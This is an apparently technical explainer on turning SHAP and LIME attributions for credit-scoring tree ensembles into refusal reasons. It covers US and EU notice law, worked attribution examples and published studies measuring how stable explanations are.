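Computing time can limit which method a lender can use. LightGBM at Sparebanken Møre took 1.7 milliseconds to score a record, so running it on 5,000 LIME copies would take 8.5 seconds. That is acceptable for a mortgage, but more than 40 times the fraud system's limit of 200 milliseconds. KernelSHAP with 1,000 subsets and 100 background borrowers would need 100,000 model runs, which would take almost three minutes. Scoring the records in larger batches could make both methods faster.

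Lundberg and colleagues estimated that general methods would need almost two days of processor time to produce explanations with little noise for their kidney disease dataset, which has 333 features. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so users don't have to check whether they have run it for long enough.

A lender can make LIME or KernelSHAP repeatable by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the random draws. This helps an auditor reproduce an old explanation, but it doesn't make the explanation more accurate. If a different seed would have produced a different main reason, fixing the seed hides that instability.

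TreeSHAP is also repeatable only in the sense that rerunning the same calculation gives the same result. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) found almost perfect agreement between TreeSHAP explanations of an XGBoost fraud model across 30 resamples of the data, but that test did not compare the path-dependent and interventional versions. To reproduce an explanation as well as a decision, a lender also needs to save the version of SHAP, the output scale and any background data.

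TreeSHAP is therefore the better choice on all three counts for a tree ensemble that the lender built. LIME and KernelSHAP are still useful when the lender can't inspect the model. For example, a bank that buys scores from a vendor may be able to submit altered applications and see the results without receiving the trees. It could then use either method if the vendor allows thousands of queries per explanation.

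## Telling a refused applicant why

SHAP and LIME produce numerical attributions, but a refused applicant needs reasons in words. US law requires those reasons to be specific and accurate, and EU law requires a meaningful explanation of how a company used the applicant's data. Neither sets out a single way to turn attributions into reasons. A lender has to make several choices, and different defensible choices can lead to different reasons in the same applicant's letter.

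### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), Congress added the duty to explain refusals in 1976. The duty is meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to help applicants improve their records or correct mistakes in them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

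Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific, principal reasons. It isn't enough to write that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet internal standards. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and the notice must either state the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

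The details are in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, an official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that administers the regulation. Four of its points matter most for credit models:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.
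- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

Together, these rules make faithfulness a legal requirement, but they do not mention stability.

Many lenders combine a model with other checks, and the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the model's score fell in a middle band and a loan officer then refused the applicant, the letter must give reasons from both the model and the officer's review. If the lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy. Running SHAP on the model would then give the wrong reasons, because the model did not make the decision.

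The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty when a lender bases a refusal even partly on a credit report. According to the Federal Reserve, the lender must disclose any credit score it used, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that hurt the score. It may list a fifth factor if one is the number of recent inquiries, meaning requests to see the applicant's report.

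These key factors explain the score, not the refusal, so listing them does not satisfy ECOA. Suppose a lender's ensemble uses a bureau score as one of 50 features. The bureau score may be low mainly because of a short credit history, while the refusal resulted mainly from missed payments. The letter then has to give both sets of reasons, and the applicant has to work out which to act on.

FCRA also defines key factors as a list in order of importance, based on their effect on the score, while ECOA has no rule about order. If rerunning an explainer on the same score swaps the top two factors, at least one of the two lists is in the wrong order. FCRA's ordering rule is probably the closest US notice law comes to requiring a stable ranking.

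### Two withdrawn circulars on complex models

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, it added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

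The footnote applies better to LIME than to TreeSHAP, which computes exact attributions once the lender has chosen how to fill in absent features. But a lender using TreeSHAP would still have had that choice to validate, because it can change the reasons given to the applicant.

*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) bars lenders from ticking the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample-form checklist of common reasons if it isn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to name something like the type of shop.

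The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, so anything written before that date will describe them as current. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB explained that it now issues guidance only when it is necessary and reduces compliance burdens. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said that, in the meantime, it would not prioritise enforcement against firms that depart from the withdrawn documents.

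The withdrawal had a limited effect on the law, because the circulars were never binding and most of their content came from Regulation B and its commentary, which remain in force. The ban on ticking the nearest reason listed on a sample form, for example, comes from the commentary on those forms. The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's explicit statement that lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations. A court could still infer this from the accuracy requirement, since a lender that has never checked its explainer will struggle to show that its reasons are accurate.

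State attorneys general and other federal agencies besides the CFPB can enforce federal consumer finance laws, and some of these laws allow private lawsuits. A National Consumer Law Center article, updated after the withdrawal, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025).

### Regulation B since July 2026

The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. The change most relevant to credit models concerns disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group, such as women or members of a racial minority. Under the old regulation, such a policy could be illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

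According to the CFPB's *Regulations and policy*, the new rule removes this test and states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral feature as a proxy for race. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under state laws and the Fair Housing Act.

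The change matters because a complex model can unintentionally widen gaps in approval rates. Alcarva's neural network, for example, had a wider gap than logistic regression until he retrained it to narrow the gap, which modestly reduced its AUC. Under the old test, an applicant to a US lender using such a network could have pointed to the retrained version as a less harmful alternative. She can no longer rely on Regulation B to make that argument.

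The rule did not change the duty to give reasons. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists three amended areas: disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* includes adverse action notices among the unchanged parts. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to vacate the rule, but the notice duty does not depend on the outcome.

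Accurate reasons may now matter more to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because she has to show intent and the notice may be her only information about what the model used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that a notice can deter discrimination only if it gives the real grounds. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give a harmless reason instead.

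States can add their own duties. From January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a lender to explain in plain language what part an automated system played in a refusal, if the system materially influenced it. The applicant can ask for the system's name and version number, correct wrong data, and request a human review where this is commercially reasonable. A federal notice satisfies Colorado's disclosure rules only if it contains what they require. If a retrained model gives the same applicant a new reason, the version number could show that the model had changed.

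### The right to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions in general. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the applicant explicitly consents. If the lender relies on the contract or consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

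It was unclear who owed this information when a lender relied on a credit bureau's score until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Without this ruling, an applicant could have faced a bureau that owed her no explanation and a lender that did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

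In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling of February 27, 2025, the court explained what applicants should receive. The case began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). The court required the company to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

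The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. It also said that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

Like Regulation B's accuracy requirement, "actually applied" implies that an explanation must be faithful, but the court did not discuss whether it must be repeatable. SmarterArticles doubts that the ruling will help applicants much. It cites three German researchers who found that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. That is true of SHAP, which describes how a model arrived at a PD of 45%, not whether the applicant would have repaid. But if the explanation cites a missed payment and she never missed one, she has found an error worth challenging.

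Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system also has the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and those that price life and health insurance.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right. The GDPR covers fully automated refusals. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation whenever their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, but it does not cover mortgages. Article 86 may therefore be most useful to mortgage applicants refused by a loan officer who used a model.

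The act's high-risk duties, which include documentation and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date is less clear. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and may have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply.

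### From attributions to reasons

Suppose a lender uses the two-tree model from the previous section and refuses anyone with a PD above 15%. An applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a short credit history has a PD of 45%. To write the letter explaining her refusal, the lender has to choose a comparison group, keep the features that raised her risk, combine related ones, put them into plain words, and rank and shorten the list.

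**Choosing a comparison group.** The previous section compared the applicant with all borrowers. She wants to know why the lender refused her and approved others, so approved borrowers are a more natural comparison. Suppose none of them has a missed payment, 40% have high debt and 10% have a short history. Their average PD is 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5%, which leaves a gap of 39.5 percentage points between her PD and theirs to explain.

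If the applicant's missed payment is the only feature present, Tree 1 averages 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28%. If only her high debt is present, Tree 1 stays at 5%, because debt has no effect without a missed payment. The interventional attributions are:

- Missed payment: ½ × (28 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 5) = 29
- High debt: ½ × (5 − 5) + ½ × (40 − 28) = 6
- Short history: 5 − 0.5 = 4.5

Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that uses a scoring system may identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results to either is also acceptable.

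A scorecard gives each factor its own points, so these shortfalls equal interventional SHAP values with the chosen applicants as background data. A tree ensemble has no separate score for each factor, because one factor's effect can depend on another. A lender therefore can't apply the commentary's methods directly and has to argue that SHAP is a reasonable substitute.

The choice of group changes the applicant's attributions as follows:

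| Comparison group | Missed payment | High debt | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 23.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Approved borrowers | 29.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Approved borrowers closest to the cut-off | 29.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |

The last row assumes that 40% of the borrowers closest to the cut-off have high debt. They all have a PD of 10%, which in this model means they have a short history too. Her short history therefore can't explain why she did worse than them, so it disappears from the letter.

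The group can also change over time. If 60% of approved borrowers had high debt instead of 40%, debt would receive only 4.0 points and short history would become the second reason, even though the model and the applicant had not changed.

Some methods use a single reference case. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) recommends one called Baseline Shapley, which needs relatively little computation because it only runs the model on mixtures of two records. But the result depends heavily on the reference, as the attributions for individual background borrowers in the previous section showed.

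*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reduces this dependence by averaging over several applicants who passed. It also cautions that attributions can add up exactly to the difference in scores even if the lender chose an unsuitable comparison.

The lender keeps only the features that raised the applicant's risk. A long time in the same job might lower her PD by 2 points, so it can't be a reason for refusing her and the lender removes it. This step is simple when each feature is treated separately, but it can affect the result if the lender later combines features.

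**Combining related features.** Credit data often contain several measures of nearly the same thing. Suppose late payments in the past 6, 12 and 24 months contribute 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5 points, and recent applications for credit contribute 2.5. Recent applications come first if the lender lists each feature separately. Combining the late payments puts them first, with 5.3 points, which describes the refusal better and leaves room for other reasons.

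Adding attributions together can mislead. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that the Shapley value of a group treated as one unit is generally not the sum of its features' values. Suppose a tree adds 12 points only when a borrower has a high balance, a low credit limit and a recent late payment, and the comparison borrower has none of these. Treated separately, the three features receive 4 points each, so balance and limit together have 8. If balance and limit are treated as one unit, the 12 points are split equally between that group and the late payment, so the group receives 6. Ordinary TreeSHAP output gives the separate values, so a lender that wants the group's value needs a different calculation.

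The order of the steps can also change which reason ranks first. Suppose a customer's balance contributes 3 points, his credit limit contributes −2, and a short time in his job contributes 2. If the lender removes negative values before combining balance and limit into one reason, credit use, that reason has 3 points and ranks first. If the lender combines them first, credit use has 1 point and ranks second.

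*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) quotes some of the phrases that Regulation B suggests for stating why an applicant was refused, such as "length of employment" and "limited credit experience". They are easy to read, but a lender can use them only if they are accurate. A broad label for a group of features may be too vague. An applicant who is given "credit use" as the reason can't tell whether her balance was too high or her limit too low, and the lender can't determine this from the group's attribution either.

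*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes four as the maximum number of reasons, but for ECOA notices the CFPB's commentary treats four only as a guide. The paper also notes that neither the statutes nor the regulation clearly defines a principal reason. The missed payment accounts for 73% of the difference between this applicant and approved borrowers. A lender could reasonably name it as the only principal reason, or name all three.

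### Reasons the applicant can't act on

The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and only time will lengthen her credit history. If these were principal reasons for the refusal, the lender still has to name them. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites analysts who argue that notices rarely give consumers anything to act on and so have limited practical value. This criticism is fair if the purpose is to help applicants get credit, but a notice can also help them find errors in their credit reports.

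The applicant may act on a reason she is given and still be refused. Paying down her debt would lower her PD to 25%, but the lender's cut-off is 15%. If she also waited until her history was no longer short, her PD would fall to 20%, which is still too high. She would not learn this from a letter listing all three reasons.

A counterfactual explanation would. It describes a change that would have led to a different decision, usually the smallest one. For an applicant x, a model f and a cut-off c, the lender looks for the alternative x′ that minimises

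d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≤ c,

where d measures the distance between the two cases. With a cut-off of 15%, the answer here is an applicant with no missed payment, whose PD would be 10%. With a cut-off of 30%, it would be enough for her to have low debt. SHAP values do not reveal this difference, because the calculation takes no account of the cut-off except perhaps in the choice of comparison group.

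*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* contrasts precise counterfactuals with principal reasons, a looser idea that comes from law. But a counterfactual's precision depends on how the lender measures distance. There is no natural way to decide whether owing $3,000 less is a smaller change than spending two more years in a job, so two reasonable scales can produce different advice. Changing one feature may also affect another. If an applicant uses her savings to pay off debt, a model that counts savings may raise her PD again.

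A tree ensemble's predictions change in steps, so the nearest counterfactual often lies just across a split. Suppose a lender tells an applicant earning $39,000 that it would have approved her at $40,000. If the lender retrains the model and the split moves to $40,500, she may earn the extra $1,000 and be refused again. The explanation was accurate for the old model, but she probably took it as a promise about her next application. A lender could reduce this risk by suggesting a change that goes well past the split, or by testing the suggestion on several retrained models.

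In the United States, a counterfactual can add to an adverse action notice but can't safely replace it. For example, "We would have approved you without the missed payment" leaves out high debt, which the lender has to disclose if it was also a principal reason. European lenders have more reason to use counterfactuals, since the Court of Justice suggested something close to them in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

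### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by FinRegLab with Stanford researchers including Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, tests how well explanation tools serve these purposes. It applies tools from seven technology companies, along with open-source ones, to credit underwriting models ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees and neural networks.

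One test was to change the features that a tool had identified for a refused applicant and compare the effect on her predicted risk with the effect of changing other features. Some tools identified features that mattered to the prediction, even when the model was complex. But different tools could identify different features for the same applicant, and no tool was best for every purpose. The identified features were less useful for showing applicants how to get approved, because changing only a few of them often wasn't enough.

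These results support using a post hoc explainer for adverse action notices if the lender has tested it on its own model, since even a well-known tool may not find the principal reasons. The problem with approval also arises with simpler models, such as a logistic regression with dozens of features, because a short list of reasons leaves out many features that contribute to a PD.

### When two valid procedures give different reasons

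An applicant's reasons can be unstable even if every calculation is exact and the lender follows the CFPB's commentary. Suppose a lender uses a scorecard with three factors, on which more points mean lower risk, and its letters give two reasons. These are one applicant's points and the averages for the two comparison groups that the commentary accepts:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
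|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Credit use | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Length of history | 10 | 22 | 15 |

Compared with applicants who just passed, the refused applicant falls furthest behind on credit use, by 20 points, and length of history, by 12. Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest behind on payment record, by 25 points, and credit use, by 20. Her payment record is the main reason in the second letter but is missing from the first. The letters differ even though the commentary accepts both methods and this model has no trees, interactions or random sampling. A tree ensemble adds more choices, such as whether to use interventional or path-dependent Shapley values.

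A lender can defend either letter because both comparisons are reasonable. The first lists how the applicant differed from people who barely got credit, and the second how she differed from a typical applicant. She will probably find the first more useful, because the people who barely got credit show what it takes to be approved. But she can't tell from the letter which group the lender used, because Regulation B does not require lenders to name it.

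Differences caused by random sampling are much harder to defend. Suppose a lender gives only one reason in its refusal letter, and LIME ranks payment record first on one run and credit use first on the next, with the same model and settings. If both are principal reasons, a letter based on either run leaves one out. If only one is, a letter based on the other run gives the wrong reason. Either way, at least one letter breaks the rule, even though the regulation doesn't mention stability.

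A lender that is free to choose its procedure could also abuse that freedom by trying several comparison groups for each refusal and picking the one that produces the least embarrassing reasons. It can guard against this by fixing the comparison group, the grouping of features and the number of reasons before it sees any results, and using them for every applicant. Its letters would then be consistent with one another, but they could still differ from those of a competitor that used the same model and made different choices.

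## Measuring whether explanations are stable

When a lender retrains a tree ensemble, the features that matter most on average usually stay at the top of the ranking, while those in the middle can move a long way. Much of the evidence concerns these averages, but an applicant is affected only if the reasons in her own letter change. Those reasons can change even when the average score is high. For example, three models can agree almost perfectly about fourteen features and still give her different second reasons.

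### One test for each source of change

A useful test changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. A lender needs four of them:

| Test | What changes | What stays fixed | What a different explanation may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the explainer | Its random seed, or the background data it draws | Model and applicant | Noise from the explainer |
| Alter the applicant's data | Her features, slightly | Model and explainer settings | An oversensitive explanation, or a real change in her PD |
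| Retrain the model | The training seed or the sample of loans | Applicants, background data and explainer settings | Similar models that rely on different features |
| Compare over time | The period the training loans come from | Applicants, background data and explainer settings | A change in what predicts default, plus the effects of retraining |

TreeSHAP passes the rerun test automatically if the background data stay the same, so the test is more useful when each run draws a new sample of background borrowers. Each LIME or KernelSHAP run needs a new random seed.

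Results from altering the applicant's data are harder to interpret, because a faithful explanation should change if the alteration moves the applicant across a split in a tree. The lender should therefore record the probability of default (PD) for every altered copy. A change in the explanation's main reason is most worrying when the PD has barely changed.

Retraining a model with only a new seed may not be enough to test whether its explanations are stable. The seed controls random choices during training, such as which loans and features each tree sees. If every tree uses all the loans and features, XGBoost normally builds the same model whatever the seed, so the test shows perfect stability. Training on a new random sample of loans is closer to what happens when a lender updates its model with another quarter's data.

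### Scoring the difference

The coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean, measures how much an attribution's size changes relative to its average. Suppose three retrained models attribute 2.7, 3.0 and 3.3 percentage points of an applicant's PD to missed payments. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the coefficient is 0.1. If the same models attribute 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 points to length of residence, its coefficient is 0.8. The average of the two coefficients is 0.45, which makes the explanation look unstable even though missed payments rank first in every run and length of residence always contributes less than 0.1 points.

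Rank measures ignore size and compare order. Spearman correlation compares two rankings of n features:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

where d is the difference between a feature's two positions. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's W covers any number of rankings, m:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

Each feature's total is the sum of its positions across the m rankings, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are the same, and close to 0 if there are many rankings and they are unrelated.

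The Jaccard overlap is closer to what an applicant sees. It takes the top few features from two rankings and divides the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If a letter gives four reasons and retraining replaces one of them, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6.

Kendall's W and the average overlap between reasons can disagree about the same models. Suppose three retrained models rank an applicant's four features ABCD, ACBD and ABDC, and her letter gives the top two as reasons. The position totals are 3 for A, 7 for B, 9 for C and 11 for D, with an average of 7.5. So S = 20.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 12.25 = 35, and W = 12 × 35 / (9 × 60) = 0.78. The models give the reasons AB, AC and AB, respectively. One pair of models has an overlap of 1, and the other two pairs each have an overlap of 1/3, since they share one of three distinct features. The average overlap is only 0.56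 because one model gives a different second reason.

Spearman correlation also fails to distinguish ranking changes that alter the reasons in the letter from those that don't. If the letter lists the top two features, changing the ranking from ABCD to ACBD replaces the second reason, while changing it to ABDC leaves the letter the same. The correlation with the original ranking is 0.8 in both cases.

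More features make the gap wider. If we add ten minor features that all three models rank last in the same order, W rises from 0.78 to 0.995 because those ten have the same ranks in every model. But the average overlap is still 0.56, and one model in three still produces a different letter. If the ten minor features were instead ordered randomly in each model, W could fall sharply even if every letter stayed the same.

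Overlap ignores the order of reasons within the list, so it stays at 1 even if the first and second reasons swap. This matters for the key factors that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires, since the lender must list them in order of importance.

Visani and colleagues introduced two measures of LIME's stability in *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020). Both compare repeated runs of LIME on the same case under the same conditions. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs select the same features. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether a feature gets similar coefficients each time. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes both as ranging from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning greater stability.

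Separate indices help locate the problem. If LIME keeps five features and the fifth is different on every run, the VSI falls. If the same five return with very different coefficients, the CSI falls. But both can be high while the order of the features changes, because variations small enough for the CSI to treat as agreement can swap two features with coefficients of about 2.0 and 2.1.

### Tests of average importance

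*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, the case study of credit card default, directly tests whether explanations stay stable when a model is retrained. The researchers trained 100 XGBoost models on data about 30,000 accounts in Taiwan, using the same settings and a different random seed each time. They fitted each tree to a random 80% of the training accounts and let it split on a random 80% of the features. The models predicted almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, the researchers ranked the features by the average size of their TreeSHAP attributions across accounts.

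*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* reports a Kendall's W of 0.98 across all 79 features. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. W was 0.93 for the top five features alone, but only 0.34 for six features in the middle of the ranking. One of these six, an indicator of a customer's repayment status in a single month, ranked in 25 different positions between 15th and 61st.

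The researchers suggest that strong features appear in early splits regardless of the random seed, and that useless ones stay at the bottom of the ranking because the trees rarely use them. Features in the middle compete with one another, so a small change early in training can determine which ones the trees use.

The 0.34 figure describes the worst cases, because the researchers chose those six features for having the most varied ranks. They had also turned 23 features into 79 columns, with a separate column for each repayment status in each month. A lender would probably combine these columns in a letter, which could hide much of the variation in rank.

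The greater limitation is that the study ranks features only by the average size of their SHAP values. Suppose 2% of borrowers have a past bankruptcy, which adds 20 percentage points to their PD. With all borrowers as background data, interventional SHAP assigns the bankruptcy feature 19.6 points for these borrowers and −0.4 for everyone else. The average absolute value is about 0.8 points, so bankruptcy could rank in the middle overall and still be the main reason for refusing most borrowers who have one.

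This makes it hard for lenders to follow the study's recommendation not to use unstable features in explanations to customers. Under the CFPB's commentary on Regulation B, a lender can't leave out a principal reason for a refusal. If a mid-ranked feature really was a principal reason, the lender has to name it, however much its average rank varies between seeds.

Uddin and Aziz report an even higher W of 0.99 for an XGBoost fraud model, but they never retrained it. They took 30 random subsamples of 200 test transactions, ranked the features by average importance in each, and compared the rankings. The result shows that the average ranking hardly depends on which 200 transactions a bank examines, but not whether a retrained model would give the same ranking or whether the reasons for blocking one payment would stay the same. The data also had more than 400 features, and any that the trees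 never used would have had zero importance in every subsample, which could have raised W as the ten minor features did above.

They did find that two explainers disagreed on a neural network that reads transactions in sequence. The network's usual SHAP method and KernelSHAP produced rankings with a Spearman correlation of only 0.49. A bank can't infer anything about its tree ensemble from this comparison. The network's W across the 30 subsamples was 0.50, much lower than XGBoost's.

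The choice of measure can change which model appears most stable, as a study outside finance shows. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares models that predict how companies ship goods from 47 features, across every pair of 20 training seeds. Over the whole feature ranking, a linear model was the most stable, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.92, while the tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. For the top five features, the tree ensembles were the most stable, with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees and 0.76 for random forests, compared with 0.38 for a neural network.

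The trees' low correlations came mainly from features with almost no importance, whose ranks changed from seed to seed. An overlap of 0.80 would result if 60% of the pairs differed in one of their five features and the rest agreed completely. A lender that looked only at whole-ranking correlations might have rejected the trees because of features that no letter would mention. However, these rankings are averages, so the top five features for an individual case could be less stable.

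### Tests of individual explanations

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, score explanations one case at a time. Their credibility index via explanation stability (CIES) measures how much an explanation changes when the data about a person contain small errors. They make 20 copies of the person's data, add random noise of about 3% to the numerical features, and explain each copy. The score is

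CIES = max(0, 1 − D/M).

M is the weighted total size of the original attributions, and D is the weighted average change in them across the copies. The weights fall with rank, so the top feature counts twice as much as the second and three times as much as the third. A score of 1 means the noise did not change the attributions.

They tested 100 applicants from German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans. The average scores were:

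| Model | CIES with TreeSHAP | CIES with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.791 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.713 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.636 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.654 |

The forest scored highest with both explainers, which makes sense because averaging many independent trees smooths out the effect of crossing a single split. LIME's lower scores probably reflect both its own sampling noise and its response to the altered data, so the two columns don't measure the same thing.

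Forests scored higher partly because their predictions barely changed. Văduva and colleagues found that the steadiness of a case's prediction accounted for about 52% of the variation in CIES for forests, but only 11% to 20% for boosted models. A forest's high score therefore reflects a smooth model at least as much as a reliable explainer. This distinction matters to a validator deciding whether to change the model or the explainer.

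The noise was also mild. Only seven of the 20 features in German Credit are numerical, and the test left the other 13 unchanged. The procedure adds the noise after rescaling the features, so 3% noise doesn't mean an applicant's income changed by about 3%.

The CIES can also be high when the main reason changes. Suppose missed payments contribute 3.0 points, debt 2.9 and credit history 1.0, and in every altered copy missed payments contribute 2.9 and debt 3.0. Debt has become the main reason, but the attributions have barely changed, so the CIES is 0.97. If every attribution halved instead, the order would stay the same but the CIES would be 0.5.

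The comparison between models also depends on the measure. Averaged over German Credit and two datasets on other subjects, random forests and CatBoost had almost the same CIES, 0.927 and 0.924. Văduva and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score, based on the largest change in an explanation relative to the change in the data. On that score, random forests got 0.84 and CatBoost 0.31. They attribute the gap mostly to unimportant features, which the worst-case score does not discount. A lender that sends applicants a few reasons should probably care more about CIES, but one that gives loan officers the full list of attributions might prefer the worst-case score.

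A lender has to test the explainer and the model separately to find out which one causes instability. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* with two seeds, one that controls training and one that controls which background cases the explainer draws. They change one seed while keeping the other fixed, produce five explanations of each test case, and compare all ten pairs.

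In one of the researchers' examples, a neural network refused a German Credit applicant with high confidence. On one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. On another run with the same model and applicant, they were three different features, namely savings, checking account status and credit history. The researchers also tested decision trees, random forests and XGBoost.

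On smaller datasets, retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer, but on larger ones it caused less. A likely reason is that retrained models become more alike as the number of loans grows, while the explainer still compares each applicant with only 100 background cases. The disagreement was also easy to miss, because two explanations could look close when measured by the size of their attributions even though their leading features differed.

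These findings apply to KernelSHAP and another sampling method, which Hwang and colleagues used for every model, including the trees. TreeSHAP with fixed background data would have removed the differences between reruns. The study is therefore a warning to lenders that explain a tree ensemble with a general-purpose tool or draw a new background sample every time they run TreeSHAP.

### Rare defaults

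Most borrowers repay, so a model may have few defaulters to learn from. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested how this affects explanations, using UK mortgages from 2016 to 2020. As they made defaults rarer in the data, both SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable. Two public credit datasets gave similar results. The tests covered random forests and XGBoost, and scored 200 individual borrowers in each of five repetitions.

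Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended the work to cost-sensitive models. During training, these models give a missed default on a large loan more weight than one on a small loan, because the lender would lose more, while ordinary models treat the two alike. They compared ordinary and cost-sensitive versions of XGBoost, random forests, logistic regression and neural networks on four public datasets of 1,000 to 112,915 loans.

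They varied the share of defaulters in the training data from 1% to 30%. At each level, they trained every model on 25 different samples and explained its predictions for the same 300 held-out applicants each time. They measured the stability of each applicant's explanations by the coefficient of variation and by sequential rank agreement, which measures how much the positions of the leading features vary, with 0 meaning complete agreement. In the example with three models and four features, A, B and C each reach the top two at least once. The variances of their positions are 0, 0.33 and 1, so the sequential rank agreement is the mean, 0.44.

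Measured by the coefficient of variation, explanations of the cost-sensitive models were less stable on all four datasets and at every default rate. Instability also rose as defaults became rarer, especially below about 5%. The instability of SHAP rankings, however, didn't rise steadily on two of the datasets.

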